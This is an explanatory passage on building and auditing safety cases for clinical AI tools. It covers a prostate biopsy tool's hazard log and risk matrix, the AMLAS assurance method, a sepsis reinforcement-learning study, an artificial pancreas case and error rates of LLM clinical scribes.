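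Patients without cancer are more likely to get a false alarm if they have more slides. Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA submissions, gives the specificity of the American version as 94%, so that version wrongly flagged about 6% of benign slides. The average case in Articulate Pro had about 8.5 slides. If errors on different slides were independent, a tool with that specificity would flag at least one slide for about 41% of patients without cancer (1 − 0.94^8.5). This is only a rough estimate, because errors on slides from the same patient are probably related.

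The study's results were of the same order. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged phase in which pathologists recorded their diagnosis before they saw the tool's output. The tool raised a false alarm in 16 of 39 benign cases at one trust (41%) and 6 of 26 at another (23%). In a later phase, when the output was available from the start, the false alarm rates at the three trusts were 10%, 18% and 0%.

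Browning and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the small number of benign cases. The later rates may also be too low, because the researchers compared the tool with final reports that pathologists wrote with its help. If a pathologist accepted a false alarm, it would count as a correct detection.

### Tracing the causes

The team then applied SHARD to the technical workflow, with help from the IT manager of a hospital pathology department. They found three possible failures: the tool could fail to process a slide, return its results late, or return results that did not match the patient. These failures can cause hazards, though they are not hazards themselves. For example, if the hospital attaches one man's results to another man's record, the second man's record may show nothing suspicious even though he has cancer.

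The published table lists mismatched patients as a cause of H1 and H2 only. A mismatch could also give a patient someone else's Gleason score, which would make it a cause of H7. The team ruled out commission because they thought it implausible that the tool would return an output nobody had requested. But the laboratory system selects slides automatically by specimen code and stain code, so a wrong code might send the tool a kind of tissue it was not designed to analyse. An auditor could ask what happens to such a slide.

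Jia and colleagues did not trace the technical failures back to root causes such as corrupted files, but they say more about the model's weak points. Out-of-focus slides can lead to missed cancers, broken cores can lead to maps that mark too little, and cores that lie close together can lead to maps that mark too much. An auditor can test the model on each of these kinds of slide.

### Rating the risks

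The team wrote its own scales. Probability is low ("unlikely to happen, rare, remote"), medium ("can happen but not frequently") or high ("likely to happen, often, frequently"). Severity has four levels:

- Negligible: no injury or slight injury.
- Minor: a minor injury from which the patient should recover.
- Moderate: a severe injury or incapacity from which the patient should recover.
- Significant: death or permanent harm.

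The team's risk matrix has three ratings: minor, moderate and major. The hazard numbers below show where the team placed each hazard.

| Probability | Negligible severity | Minor severity | Moderate severity | Significant severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minor | Moderate | Major | Major |
| Medium | Minor | Moderate (H5) | Moderate (H7) | Major |
| Low | Minor (H3, H8) | Minor (H4, H6) | Minor | Moderate (H1, H2) |

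H1, a missed cancer, has low probability and significant severity, so its overall rating is moderate. H3, a misplaced focus, has low probability and negligible severity, so its rating is minor. H7, a discrepant grade, has medium probability and moderate severity, so its rating is moderate. Jia and colleagues concluded that all eight risks were acceptable and needed no further controls.

The definitions of the ratings contradict the severity scale. The paper defines a moderate risk as one where "non-serious injury" is possible, yet it gives that rating to H1 and H2, whose severity is death or permanent harm, and to H7, whose severity is severe injury. Similarly, it defines a minor risk as one where no injury is possible, but the rating also covers hazards of low probability and moderate severity. A hospital board that read only the final column would think a missed cancer could do no serious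 harm. The simplest repair is to define each rating by the action it requires, such as "a named director must accept this risk in writing", and leave the description of injuries to the severity scale.

A less obvious problem is that Jia and colleagues estimated the likelihood of the hazard rather than the likelihood of harm. They reasoned that clinicians are good at stopping errors before they reach patients and that the first task is to understand the tool. This choice is cautious for H1, because many missed slides do not lead to harm.

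The team describes its ratings as the risk before clinicians intervene, but it did not apply that definition consistently. It rated H8 negligible because pathologists can go back to working without the tool, and H3 negligible partly because pathologists rarely rely on the focus alone. An auditor should ask for two ratings of each hazard, one assuming the pathologist catches the error and one assuming the pathologist misses it.

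The reasons given for the severity of H7 also need checking. One is that the grading module runs only on slides the detection module has flagged, but this affects how often a discrepant grade appears, not how much harm it does. The other reason is better, since doctors choose a treatment using blood tests, the stage of the cancer and other information as well as the Gleason score. But Browning and colleagues report three patients for whom a changed grade might have altered the treatment offered.

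The probabilities themselves came from the team's experience with the tool, because measured frequencies were not yet available. The results published in 2026 allow a partial check:

- The low probability for H1 looks reasonable for whole cases. In the staged phase the tool missed 11 of 321 cases that were cancerous or suspicious, and only two of the 11 were definite cancers. In the later phase it missed six of 477, none of them definite cancers.
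- The low probability for H2 is harder to defend, given false alarms in 23% to 41% of benign cases in the staged phase. As a share of all the cases in that phase the figure is about 6%, so the answer depends on the denominator, which the scale does not specify.
- The medium probability for H7 looks too low. The tool and the unassisted pathologist agreed on the grade group, a five-point simplification of the Gleason score, in about 63% of cancer cases at one trust and 51% at the other.

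These differences matter because raising the probability of H2 from low to medium, or of H7 from medium to high, would make that hazard's rating major, and the team's own rules require staff to mitigate every major risk. There are good arguments against raising H7. Pathologists also disagree with one another, and the tool was more than one grade group away from the pathologist in only 7% and 13% of cancer cases. But a hazard log should include those arguments, along with numerical limits for "low", "medium" and "high".

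### Drawing a bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram puts the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Risk controls appear as barriers on the lines connecting them. Barriers on the left make the hazard less likely, and those on the right limit the damage it causes. If every barrier is on the right, the team should look for a way to prevent the hazard.

The published example diagram covers H3. It shows a single cause on the left, a detection model that misidentifies suspicious areas, and a single consequence on the right, failure to detect the cancer on that slide. Testing and tuning the model should make the error rarer. If it happens anyway, the tissue map may show the pathologist the real tumour elsewhere on the slide, and training and instructions discourage reliance on one point. The paper counts five controls in the diagram besides the pathologist,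 but its hazard table numbers only four for H3. One line in the table combines several kinds of testing, which may explain the difference, but an auditor should reconcile the two counts.

In an earlier study of Paige, a pathologist correctly called a slide cancerous, then changed the answer to benign because the tool had flagged the slide but placed the focus on benign tissue. Jia and colleagues cite this incident but still give successful detection as the worst credible consequence of H3. They argue that the older version had no tissue map and that pathologists in the new deployment had coped. They accept that the severity would have to change if pathologists became less vigilant over time.

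A hazard's worst credible consequence should not be based on a short run of good experience, especially when someone has already recorded a worse consequence. If H3 had significant severity, its rating would rise from minor to moderate even at low probability. The tissue map may also be a weaker barrier than it looks. According to the hazard table, the same detection model produces both the focus and the map, so a slide that the model processes incorrectly could make both wrong. In the paper's one example, the map marked the tumour but also some benign tissue. An auditor would want to know how often the map is right when the focus is wrong.

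### Controls that depend on the pathologist

User training and instructions for use appear as controls for all eight hazards. For four of them, H4 to H7, the only other control is the developer's testing of the model. Under the instructions, pathologists make the final decision themselves, so in practice their attention is the main safeguard against an error reaching the patient. RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database* reports that the FDA also expected qualified pathologists, along with clinical information and other tests, to reduce the risk from false results.

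Safety practitioners usually consider such controls weak. The NFCC's *Hierarchy of control*, guidance for British fire services, ranks administrative controls, such as training and instructions, below eliminating a hazard, substituting something safer or engineering a barrier. People forget training, and new staff may never receive it. The AI button is a stronger control because the software hides the output by default, although a pathologist can still click it immediately.

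The hazard table describes the training as "extensive". Browning and colleagues report that it consisted of software sessions led by pathologists, written material and about 20 example cases, followed by a small pilot. That may have been enough for the 11 participants, all specialists in this field, but it is weaker preparation for a general pathologist who joins the hospital a year later. Attendance records would show only that pathologists received the training, so the auditor also needs evidence that they catch the tool's errors.

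The team also lists immunohistochemistry as a control for H1 and H2. This extra stain helps a pathologist decide whether doubtful tissue is cancer. But once pathologists had the tool, the share of cases in which they requested the stain fell from 39% to 24% at one trust, and there were large falls at the other two. This was probably because the tool made them more certain, and Browning and colleagues present it as a saving. It also means that staff used one of the safety case's controls less often. Whether this matters depends on which tests they dropped, and an auditor could sample cases where the tool and the pathologist agreed and no stain was requested.

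### What the deployment analysis added

Jia and colleagues compared their hazards with the developer's hazard log, which was far longer than their own table, and found three kinds of change.

One general entry in the log, for false grading or measurement of cancer, became four specific hazards, H4 to H7, which staff can count and respond to separately. The risk from H3 went down because the British version of the tool includes the tissue map, which the American version lacked. The hospital had also added a control called contextual launch, which creates a unique link for each patient inside the laboratory information system so that the pathologist opens the results from the right record.

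Contextual launch addresses a risk that the hospital had created by removing patients' identities. The team judged that the new control and the new risk roughly balanced, so it left the ratings of H1 and H2 unchanged, but it gave no figures for either. In *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, advises designers to make sure that a measure against one hazard does not disproportionately increase others. It also prefers removing a hazard to controlling it. Jia and colleagues mention that the hospital might drop the privacy requirement if it adopts the tool permanently. That would remove this source of mismatches but reduce patients' privacy, and the safety case should record who weighs the two effects.

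The paper concludes that deployment revealed new hazards that nobody could have identified during development, but its own comparison supports a weaker claim. H4 to H7 refine a hazard the developer had already logged, and the developer could have analysed errors in the tissue map when it added the map. The best evidence for a separate analysis at each hospital is the privacy step, which was specific to this site.

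Few hospitals could repeat the comparison as easily, because this team included the developer's staff. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, an English deployer has the right to request the manufacturer's safety case report, which should list any controls the manufacturer has passed on to the deployer. An auditor can at least compare that report with the hospital's log.

### Walking down the argument

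The top goal, G0, is that "sufficient controls are in place" for the risks of deploying the tool in the hospital. The hospital and the risk matrix form its context. A strategy then divides the argument by hazard into four goals. G1 covers missed cancers and G2 false alarms. G3 combines the five hazards in which the label is right but another part of the output is wrong, and G4 covers delays. Beneath these are five leaf claims:

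| Leaf claim | Supports | What it has to establish | What to ask for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| G5 | G1 | Testing, instructions, training and extra staining control the model's false negatives | Miss rates on this hospital's slides |
| G6 | G1 and G2 | Contextual launch controls mismatched patients | Results of deliberate attempts to mix up two patients |
| G7 | G2 | Similar measures control the model's false positives | False alarm rates per slide and per patient |
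| G8 | G3 | Testing, instructions and training control wrong locations, maps and grades, with the tissue map as an extra control for H3 | Separate results for each of H3 to H7 |
| G9 | G4 | Retries, warnings and safe software design control failed or late processing | A log of slides that failed, came late or went unanalysed |

All five have the hollow diamond that marks an undeveloped claim. The diagram therefore shows which controls the team relies on, but contains no evidence that any of them works. Jia and colleagues call it a snapshot and expect the evidence to come from the wider evaluation and from local clinical safety teams. An auditor who received only this version could report that the structure is reasonable but would have to report G0 as unsupported.

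The structure also has problems. "Sufficient" is defined only by the matrix, which has contradictory ratings. No goal covers the completeness of the hazard list, although FDA recommended a separate argument on that point for infusion pumps, and over-reliance shows why one is needed. G8 combines two different models and five hazards in a single claim, so good results for tissue maps could hide poor results for grading. Jia and colleagues also warn that a standard measure of agreement may be a poor guide to grading performance if confusing Gleason patterns 3 and 4 does more harm than confusing 4 and 5. It would be better to split G8 into at least three claims, on location, maps and grades.

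Jia and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They had little operational data, so their analysis was mostly qualitative and they could not check their probabilities against measured frequencies. They did not study how pathologists and the tool influence each other, so they could not fully evaluate how well the two work together. They add that the same hazard may matter more or less in another hospital, and call for continued monitoring of the tool's outputs and the pathologists' decisions.

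The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) announced the results of Articulate Pro with more confidence. The study provides useful evidence for G5, G7 and G8. In the staged phase, pathologists changed 21 of 386 reports after seeing the tool's output and resolving disagreements. But the study did not follow patients' long-term outcomes or systematically record technical problems such as failed scans, so G9 has little support. Browning and colleagues refer readers to the safety case by Jia and colleagues for safety considerations, and that safety case leaves its evidence to the wider evaluation. Neither publication places the measured results under the leaf claims or revises the ratings to match. A hospital that wants to rely on the announcement should ask the trusts for their current safety case and hazard log, and check whether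 anyone has updated H2 and H7 since the results came out.

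## Arguing the safety of the trained model

The hospital's safety case for the prostate tool lists the developer's testing of the model as a control for most of the tool's hazards, but it contains no argument that the testing was good enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building that argument in six stages that run alongside the model's development. Each stage produces documents, called artefacts, and ends with the developer citing them to fill in a template in Goal Structuring Notation. The completed templates form a safety case for the model, which becomes part of the safety case for the whole product.

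AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before release and do not keep learning in use. It is voluntary, and a developer who has never heard of it may hold the same information in a device file. An auditor can therefore use its artefacts as a list of things to ask for, whatever the developer calls them. The guidance gives each artefact a letter code, but asking by name is safer because *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the last stage and reused some of the codes. In 2021, DD was a log of the model's expected errors, but it is now a log of assumptions about deployment. The table follows the 2025 version.

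| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its setting and the model's role | The safety requirements that the model and its computer must meet |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements from stage 1 | Measurable requirements for the model; results of checking that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data management | The measurable requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; results of checking them |
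| 4. Model learning | The measurable requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The measurable requirements; the model; verification data | Verification results; a justification of the verification data |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system, its setting and the computers it will run on | A log of assumptions; a report on the computers; an integration test plan and its results |

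### Setting the scope

In the first stage, the developer decides which of the safety requirements from the hazard analysis the model has to meet. These requirements do not yet mention machine learning. One for the X-ray tool might be that an X-ray showing a collapsed lung moves to the front of the queue within two minutes, a requirement that a nurse sorting the images by hand could also meet.

How strict the requirement must be depends on what else protects the patient, so the developer needs a good description of the clinical setting. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among intensive care patients with COVID-19. Such models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand for beds. A description that said only "adults in intensive care" would omit these criteria. The description of the model should also list the types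 of scanner it can take input from and their settings.

The template for this stage includes an explicit assumption that the hazard analysis identified the right requirements, and nothing later in AMLAS tests it. For example, the prostate team did not list over-reliance as a hazard, so over-reliance would not have led to any model requirement. A developer could complete all six stages correctly without anyone noticing the omission.

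### From a hazard to a number

The second stage of AMLAS turns each requirement into something a test can measure. The resulting requirements must cover at least performance and robustness. Performance requirements set levels for measures such as the share of collapsed lungs the tool flags. Robustness requirements state the variations in patients, equipment and conditions under which the model must still reach those levels.

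Suppose that Hospital H sees 200 collapsed lungs a year on emergency X-rays, and its safety plan accepts that at most two of those patients will wait more than four hours for a radiologist. Suppose also that radiologists read 80% of unflagged images within four hours. The tool can then miss ten patients a year, because radiologists will reach eight of them in time. It must therefore flag at least 95% of the collapsed lungs. A second requirement has to limit false alarms, since a tool that flagged every image would miss nobody but leave the queue unchanged. A robustness requirement might add that the tool must meet both requirements for every portable scanner and for images rotated by up to 15 degrees, a range that Hawkins and colleagues use in a chest X-ray example.

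This translation can fail if its assumptions are wrong. The 95% figure assumes that radiologists read 80% of unflagged images in time, which depends on staffing. If they read only 60% in time, a tool that passes every test of the model will still delay four patients a year, twice the limit. The calculation also assumes that the tool's misses are no more common at night, when fewer radiologists are working.

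The chosen measure may also fail to capture the original requirement. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. They first require the detector to find the sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, to report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then replace these requirements with one combined score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector that raised no false alarms could reach that score while missing the sign in one frame in ten, twice the rate the original requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues say that the developer must show that the three original requirements still hold, and an auditor should ask for that proof.

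Developers of medical AI often use a similar summary, the area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. It measures a model's performance across every possible alarm threshold, but a hospital will use only one.

Most measures also count all errors equally. A large collapse that presses on the heart can kill much faster than a small one, and a tool could flag 95% of collapsed lungs while missing several of the most dangerous. Finally, developers can lose track of a requirement that doesn't depend on the model alone. The two-minute limit also depends on the hospital's network, so testing only the model cannot show that the limit is met. Under AMLAS, the developer should record any such requirement so that somebody else takes it on. A list of model requirements with no record of what it leaves out is a warning sign.

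Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want from a system and what its written requirements capture. Developers check for this gap through expert review or by simulating a system that obeys the requirements. A review signed only by data scientists is weak evidence, because the question is largely clinical. Paterson and colleagues still list the definition of precise safety metrics as an open problem. An auditor can therefore expect a written derivation with assumptions that someone could check, but not a standard formula.

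### Data, training and verification

Much of a trained model's specification is implicit in its data, so the third stage sets requirements for the data too. The data should be relevant to the setting, complete enough to cover the variations in the robustness requirements, accurate, and balanced between the groups that matter. The training data for DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure was poorly balanced, since 93.6% of the patients were male and hospitals would use the model for women too. The data's accuracy depends heavily on its labels. In one study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model's errors fell by 30% when the specialists who labelled the images resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

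The data log should explain what the team discarded, changed or filled in, because the final number of records alone would not show these choices. Clinical records often have gaps, and the guidance gives the example of a developer who estimates missing blood pressures from patients' ages. That could be reasonable in a tool that predicts heart disease, but it would be dangerous in a sepsis tool, because a patient in shock with no recorded pressure would be given one that looks normal.

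The team prepares three sets of data. It uses development data to train and tune the model, and internal test data to choose between candidate models. The developers do not see the verification data until they consider a model ready for release. Otherwise, they could fix the particular failures in that set without fixing the general fault behind them.

In the fourth stage, the developers train many candidate models and log their reasons for each important decision. Several candidates may meet the requirements, and choosing one usually means accepting more of one error to get less of another. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) applied AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system in a simulator and found that the formula for ranking candidates settles these trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it. In a medical project, the team should include a clinician. If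 the log omits the rejected candidates, an auditor cannot tell whether anyone weighed missed cancers against false alarms.

The internal test results should also show which mistakes the model made, because an overall accuracy figure does not. Hawkins and colleagues describe a retinal referral system whose model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, while one specialist made the same mistake 20 times.

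The fifth stage, verification, must be done by people sufficiently independent of the developers, and more critical models require more independence. AMLAS requires at least one check for every model requirement, so an auditor can begin by matching the requirements to the checks. The testers look for realistic conditions that make the model fail. Their data therefore contain a larger share of difficult cases than a normal week in the hospital, and the resulting score may understate everyday performance. A very high score can mean that the testers tried only easy cases.

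Some teams add formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model has some property for every input within a range. The property may have little clinical meaning. For example, a proof that the model's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly gives almost no information about what happens when a patient moves during the scan. AMLAS calls for a written justification that the formal property represents the real requirement. Without that justification, even a sound proof is weak evidence.

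### Putting the model into the product

The sixth stage of the 2021 version centred on predicting the model's errors and testing the whole system in realistic scenarios. In the 2025 version, the developer also records its assumptions about the computers, the patients and the sources of the images, then checks the real platform against that record and repeats tests on it. These checks matter because developers sometimes compress a model to fit on smaller computers by storing its internal numbers less precisely, which can make it less accurate.

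To test integration, the makers of the X-ray tool could run the same 500 images through their own version and the hospital's installation, and explain every difference. They could also use a shadow deployment, in which the tool processes live cases while staff keep using the existing system. An integration report that shows only that results appear on the screen is weak. The last claim in the template is that someone will notice and respond if the assumptions stop being true, so the file should include a monitoring plan that names the people responsible.

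### The AI Clinician study

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an early application of AMLAS to a medical model. The model, AI Clinician, is an experimental sepsis system that suggests doses of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). AMLAS was not mainly designed for models like this one, which learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model is trained to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. The reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care.

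There is no agreed rule for a safe dose in sepsis, so the team used expert opinion and published research to describe four situations in which a decision looked clearly wrong, covering too little and too much of each treatment. The table shows how often clinicians made these decisions in MIMIC-III, a database of past intensive care records. Pressures are in mm Hg, and central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

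| Scenario | Patient | Decision counted as unsafe | Clinicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | The maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
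| D | Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The maximum fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

For each recorded situation, the researchers compared what the clinician did with what the model would have recommended. Because doctors disagree about where low blood pressure begins, they repeated the comparison at a range of thresholds. The model chose the unsafe option significantly less often than the clinicians did in scenarios A, B and D, and there was no significant difference in C.

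They then changed the reward to subtract 30 points, a figure they found by trial and error, for any decision that matched one of the four scenarios, and trained a new version of the model. Clinicians had made one of the unsafe decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. The original model did so at 20,079 and the retrained one at 18,929, or 1.9%. The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but the original model had already achieved more than half of that reduction.

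The researchers also estimated how much reward each set of decisions would earn. The median was 90 for the retrained model, 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. They concluded that the model had become safer without losing much performance. Some fall in reward was inevitable, since the new scoring subtracts points that the old one did not. But the estimates came from records of patients whom clinicians had treated, so the study could not assess how those patients would have fared on the model's doses.

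The comparison with clinicians is also weak because a doctor may have had a good reason for an "unsafe" decision that the database does not contain. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and they may deliberately keep pressure high after some kinds of bleeding around the brain. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but acknowledge that some dying patients probably remained. A model that makes fewer "unsafe" decisions may therefore be departing from sound clinical judgement rather than avoiding mistakes.

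AMLAS gives grounds for two more objections. The published totals come from the training data, so they belong with the development evidence of stage 4 and cannot serve as independent verification. The researchers also tested the new model on the same four scenarios they had penalised in training. The results show that the penalty worked, but not that the model handles other hazards better, including some the researchers mention, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure.

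An auditor might also ask why the developer relied on a penalty when 18,929 unsafe recommendations remained. A fixed rule outside the model could block every one of them. But it would also block the maximum dose for the occasional patient who needs it, so it might be better to warn the doctor and require confirmation. The developer should explain the choice in the safety case.

The study left out data management and testing in a hospital, and described the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stood. Paterson and colleagues now cite the study mainly as an example of the first two stages, where clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define the unsafe scenarios together. They still list reinforcement learning as future work for AMLAS, so a developer who applies AMLAS to a reinforcement learning model today has to adapt much of it without detailed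 guidance.

### Trying AMLAS in the health service

NHS Digital, then the English health service's technology body, examined whether medical companies could use AMLAS. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) describes three one-hour workshops with each of two companies. One made a tool that reads mammograms, and the other predicted which patients were likely to need unplanned care.

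Both companies thought they could follow the method, and already produced much of the content for its first stage. But neither traced its model's requirements back to hazards in the wider system. They mostly inferred safety from performance, and the mammogram company said it found it hard to separate improved safety from improved performance. The other company wanted an area under the curve above 0.80 and no missed patients among those who later died or suffered similarly extreme events. The requirement on missed patients is clearly linked to harm, but the area under the curve threshold needs the kind of derivation set out in stage 2 of AMLAS. Neither company had set explicit safety requirements for its data.

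Laher and colleagues judged the companies' handling of test data to be consistent with AMLAS, which seems generous because both companies described splitting their data into two sets and AMLAS calls for three. One company held back 25% "for validation and reporting purposes". If its engineers used that data to choose between models, the results they reported from it would overstate the chosen model's performance. The same company noted that extra data for verification can be hard to obtain, which is a real difficulty for a small developer.

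The review concluded that AMLAS suited healthcare but needed supplementary guidance. It found that the method covered too little about monitoring and changing a model after release, and gave the hospital no explicit role in deployment. These findings are plausible, but the exercise was small, and it was not very independent because its authors included employees of both companies and Ibrahim Habli, who helped write AMLAS. Borg and colleagues, who had no part in creating the method, give a better idea of the work involved. They had to produce 34 artefacts, and their safety case was large even though they had deliberately chosen a simple driving scenario.

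The health service's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, addresses several of these points. It recommends that clinicians help describe the care pathway, set the safety requirements, check the data and test the installed product. It asks developers to justify each performance measure clinically and to consider requirements that are hard to quantify, such as whether users can understand the output. It also asks them to consider bias explicitly, because AMLAS does not name it among its four data properties, and warns that records from the hospital that will use the tool can still be biased. Developers should also set a requirement for drift, meaning changes in patients or practice that make past results a poor guide, and agree with the hospital who will monitor the model and who will manage changes.

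The guidance's table of places for clinical input omits model learning, where the developer chooses between candidate models and so decides how to trade missed cases against false alarms. The table is not meant to be exhaustive, but a developer who followed it literally could leave that decision to engineers. The guidance also uses claim numbers from the 2021 templates. For example, it places routine monitoring under claim G6.3, which concerns integration testing in the 2025 version. An auditor needs to know which version the developer used before reporting that something is missing.

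### Two medical variants

In 2019, Picardi, Hawkins and two colleagues published a pattern for arguing the assurance of machine learning in medical diagnosis systems, and all four later helped to write AMLAS. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) identifies it as the only earlier assurance pattern for machine learning in healthcare. The paper adds that neither this pattern nor AMLAS came with evidence from a real medical application. Its own assurance case provides some evidence for an artificial pancreas, which measures glucose in a person with type 1 diabetes and adjusts the insulin itself every few minutes, whereas a clinician normally decides how to act on a diagnostic tool's output.

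Bagheri and colleagues split the argument into two claims, that the controller gives safe doses if the glucose predictions are accurate and that the prediction model is safe. They develop only the second. They also mark each place where the argument must specify whether it applies to one patient or a population, because people respond differently to insulin and a threshold that is safe for one may be wrong for another. A diagnostic safety case could use the same marks wherever a requirement depends on age or body size.

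The model predicts glucose for the next 30 minutes. Its typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, far below the researchers' limit of 12. They then used formal verification to check whether it had learned basic physiology, such as that meals raise glucose and insulin lowers it. At first the model violated every property they checked. Some properties held after the researchers narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. A larger network passed some of the checks that the first model had failed, but it also failed one that the first had passed. Adjusting a property until the model passes is useful for research, but in a safety case clinicians have to set the threshold.

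The data help explain why the average error was so small despite these failures. They came from a simulator, and 99.75% of the readings were in the normal range, so the average barely reflects how the model performed when glucose was dangerously low. The researchers had also removed ten of the 30 virtual patients, including half the children, because the simulator had produced negative glucose values for them, which are impossible.

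A model could pass a check without meeting the requirement behind it. For example, the requirement that insulin lowers glucose became a formula under which, after a large enough dose, at least one of the next six predictions must fall below a set level. A model that ignored insulin and always predicted low glucose would satisfy this formula. Bagheri and colleagues say their formulas match their requirements exactly, but this example shows a clear semantic gap between the two. They left the claim about deployment undeveloped, so their case could not yet support connecting the model to an insulin pump.

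## Safety cases for clinical tools built on language models

AMLAS assumes that a developer chooses the training data and trains a model for one clinical task. A company that builds a product on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, usually does neither. It pays another company for access to a general-purpose model, writes standing instructions for it (a prompt), and may supply documents for it to use. The product's safety case depends on a model that nobody designed for clinical use and that the product's makers cannot fully inspect.

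The output is also much harder to specify. The X-ray tool either flags an image or doesn't, so a test can count both kinds of mistake, but an LLM can produce any sentence. Its behaviour changes with the prompt and the documents, so a test result applies only to one combination of model, prompt and documents. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model's owner may update it without notice, and that evaluators often have no agreed right answer. Two good doctors would write different notes of the same consultation. Users can also ask an LLM for things the manufacturer never intended, such as a diagnosis.

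### From a conversation to a medical record

The most familiar example is the AI scribe, which NHS documents call ambient voice technology. It records a consultation, transcribes it and uses an LLM to write a clinical note, often following a template that the clinician can edit. It may also draft letters, suggest clinical codes or add the note to the patient's record. The table gives hypothetical examples of what can go wrong.

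| Hazard | Example | Why a clinician might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | The note of a telephone call includes "chest clear" | The phrase is routine in a clinical note |
| Omission | A penicillin allergy is missing from the note | The clinician has to remember what the patient said |
| Wrong attribution | The note gives the patient a heart attack that the patient's mother had | The words themselves are in the transcript |
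| Wrong word | The note names a drug that sounds like the one prescribed | The drug exists and the sentence reads well |
| Wrong status | A treatment the doctor decided against appears as given | The doctor did discuss it |

Several of these have already happened. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found errors in both drug names and diagnoses. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes and found that two added physical examinations to notes of telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

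Such an error may not affect the patient for months. A doctor who later reads "chest clear" has no recording to check it against and may reasonably conclude that an earlier examination ruled something out. The hazard log should therefore cover later readers of the record as well as the clinician who approves the note, because that clinician is usually the last person who can catch the mistake.

### Measuring error rates

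*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) combines a classification of errors, a procedure for comparing versions of the team's software, and a method for judging clinical harm. It is the largest study to check clinical notes written by LLMs sentence by sentence, with 50 doctors annotating 12,999 sentences. The doctors found hallucinations, meaning content the consultation did not support, in 1.47% of the note sentences (about 191) and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. Most of the research team worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe, so the study is not independent. Because the team was comparing versions, an auditor should also ask which version a quoted rate describes.

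Clinicians sign whole notes, and a low hallucination rate per sentence can mean a high rate per note. If a note has 20 sentences and hallucinations occur independently, a rate of 1.47% per sentence means about 26% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853^20). Errors probably cluster, which would lower this share, but a hospital that saw only the 1.47% figure would misjudge how much checking its staff had to do.

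Fox and colleagues measured the share of notes that contained at least one error. They ran 142 consultations through the three products and obtained 565 notes. Most of the consultations were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, or American outpatient encounters, and the researchers wrote the other 40. AI models identified 13,678 possible errors, and a filter for importance reduced these to 5,898. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained. By this count, 31.3% of notes contained an error. The share falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded, which a connected patient record might have prevented.

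The result depended heavily on the instructions to the reviewing models. When the researchers re-reviewed a sample of the candidates with one model and changed only its instruction, a strict version upheld 9.3% of them and a lenient version 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified error, depending on the standard. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors that had survived strict review, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the physician also judged all nine rejected candidates in the sample to be genuine failures. The 31.3% is therefore better read as the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute.

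The standard can also change which hazard looks most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in the human audits that Fox and colleagues used for comparison, but only 23.1% of their own findings. When another study also counted the share of notes with omissions, it found 18%, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found. A manufacturer should not rank its hazards by published frequencies without checking how the researchers counted errors.

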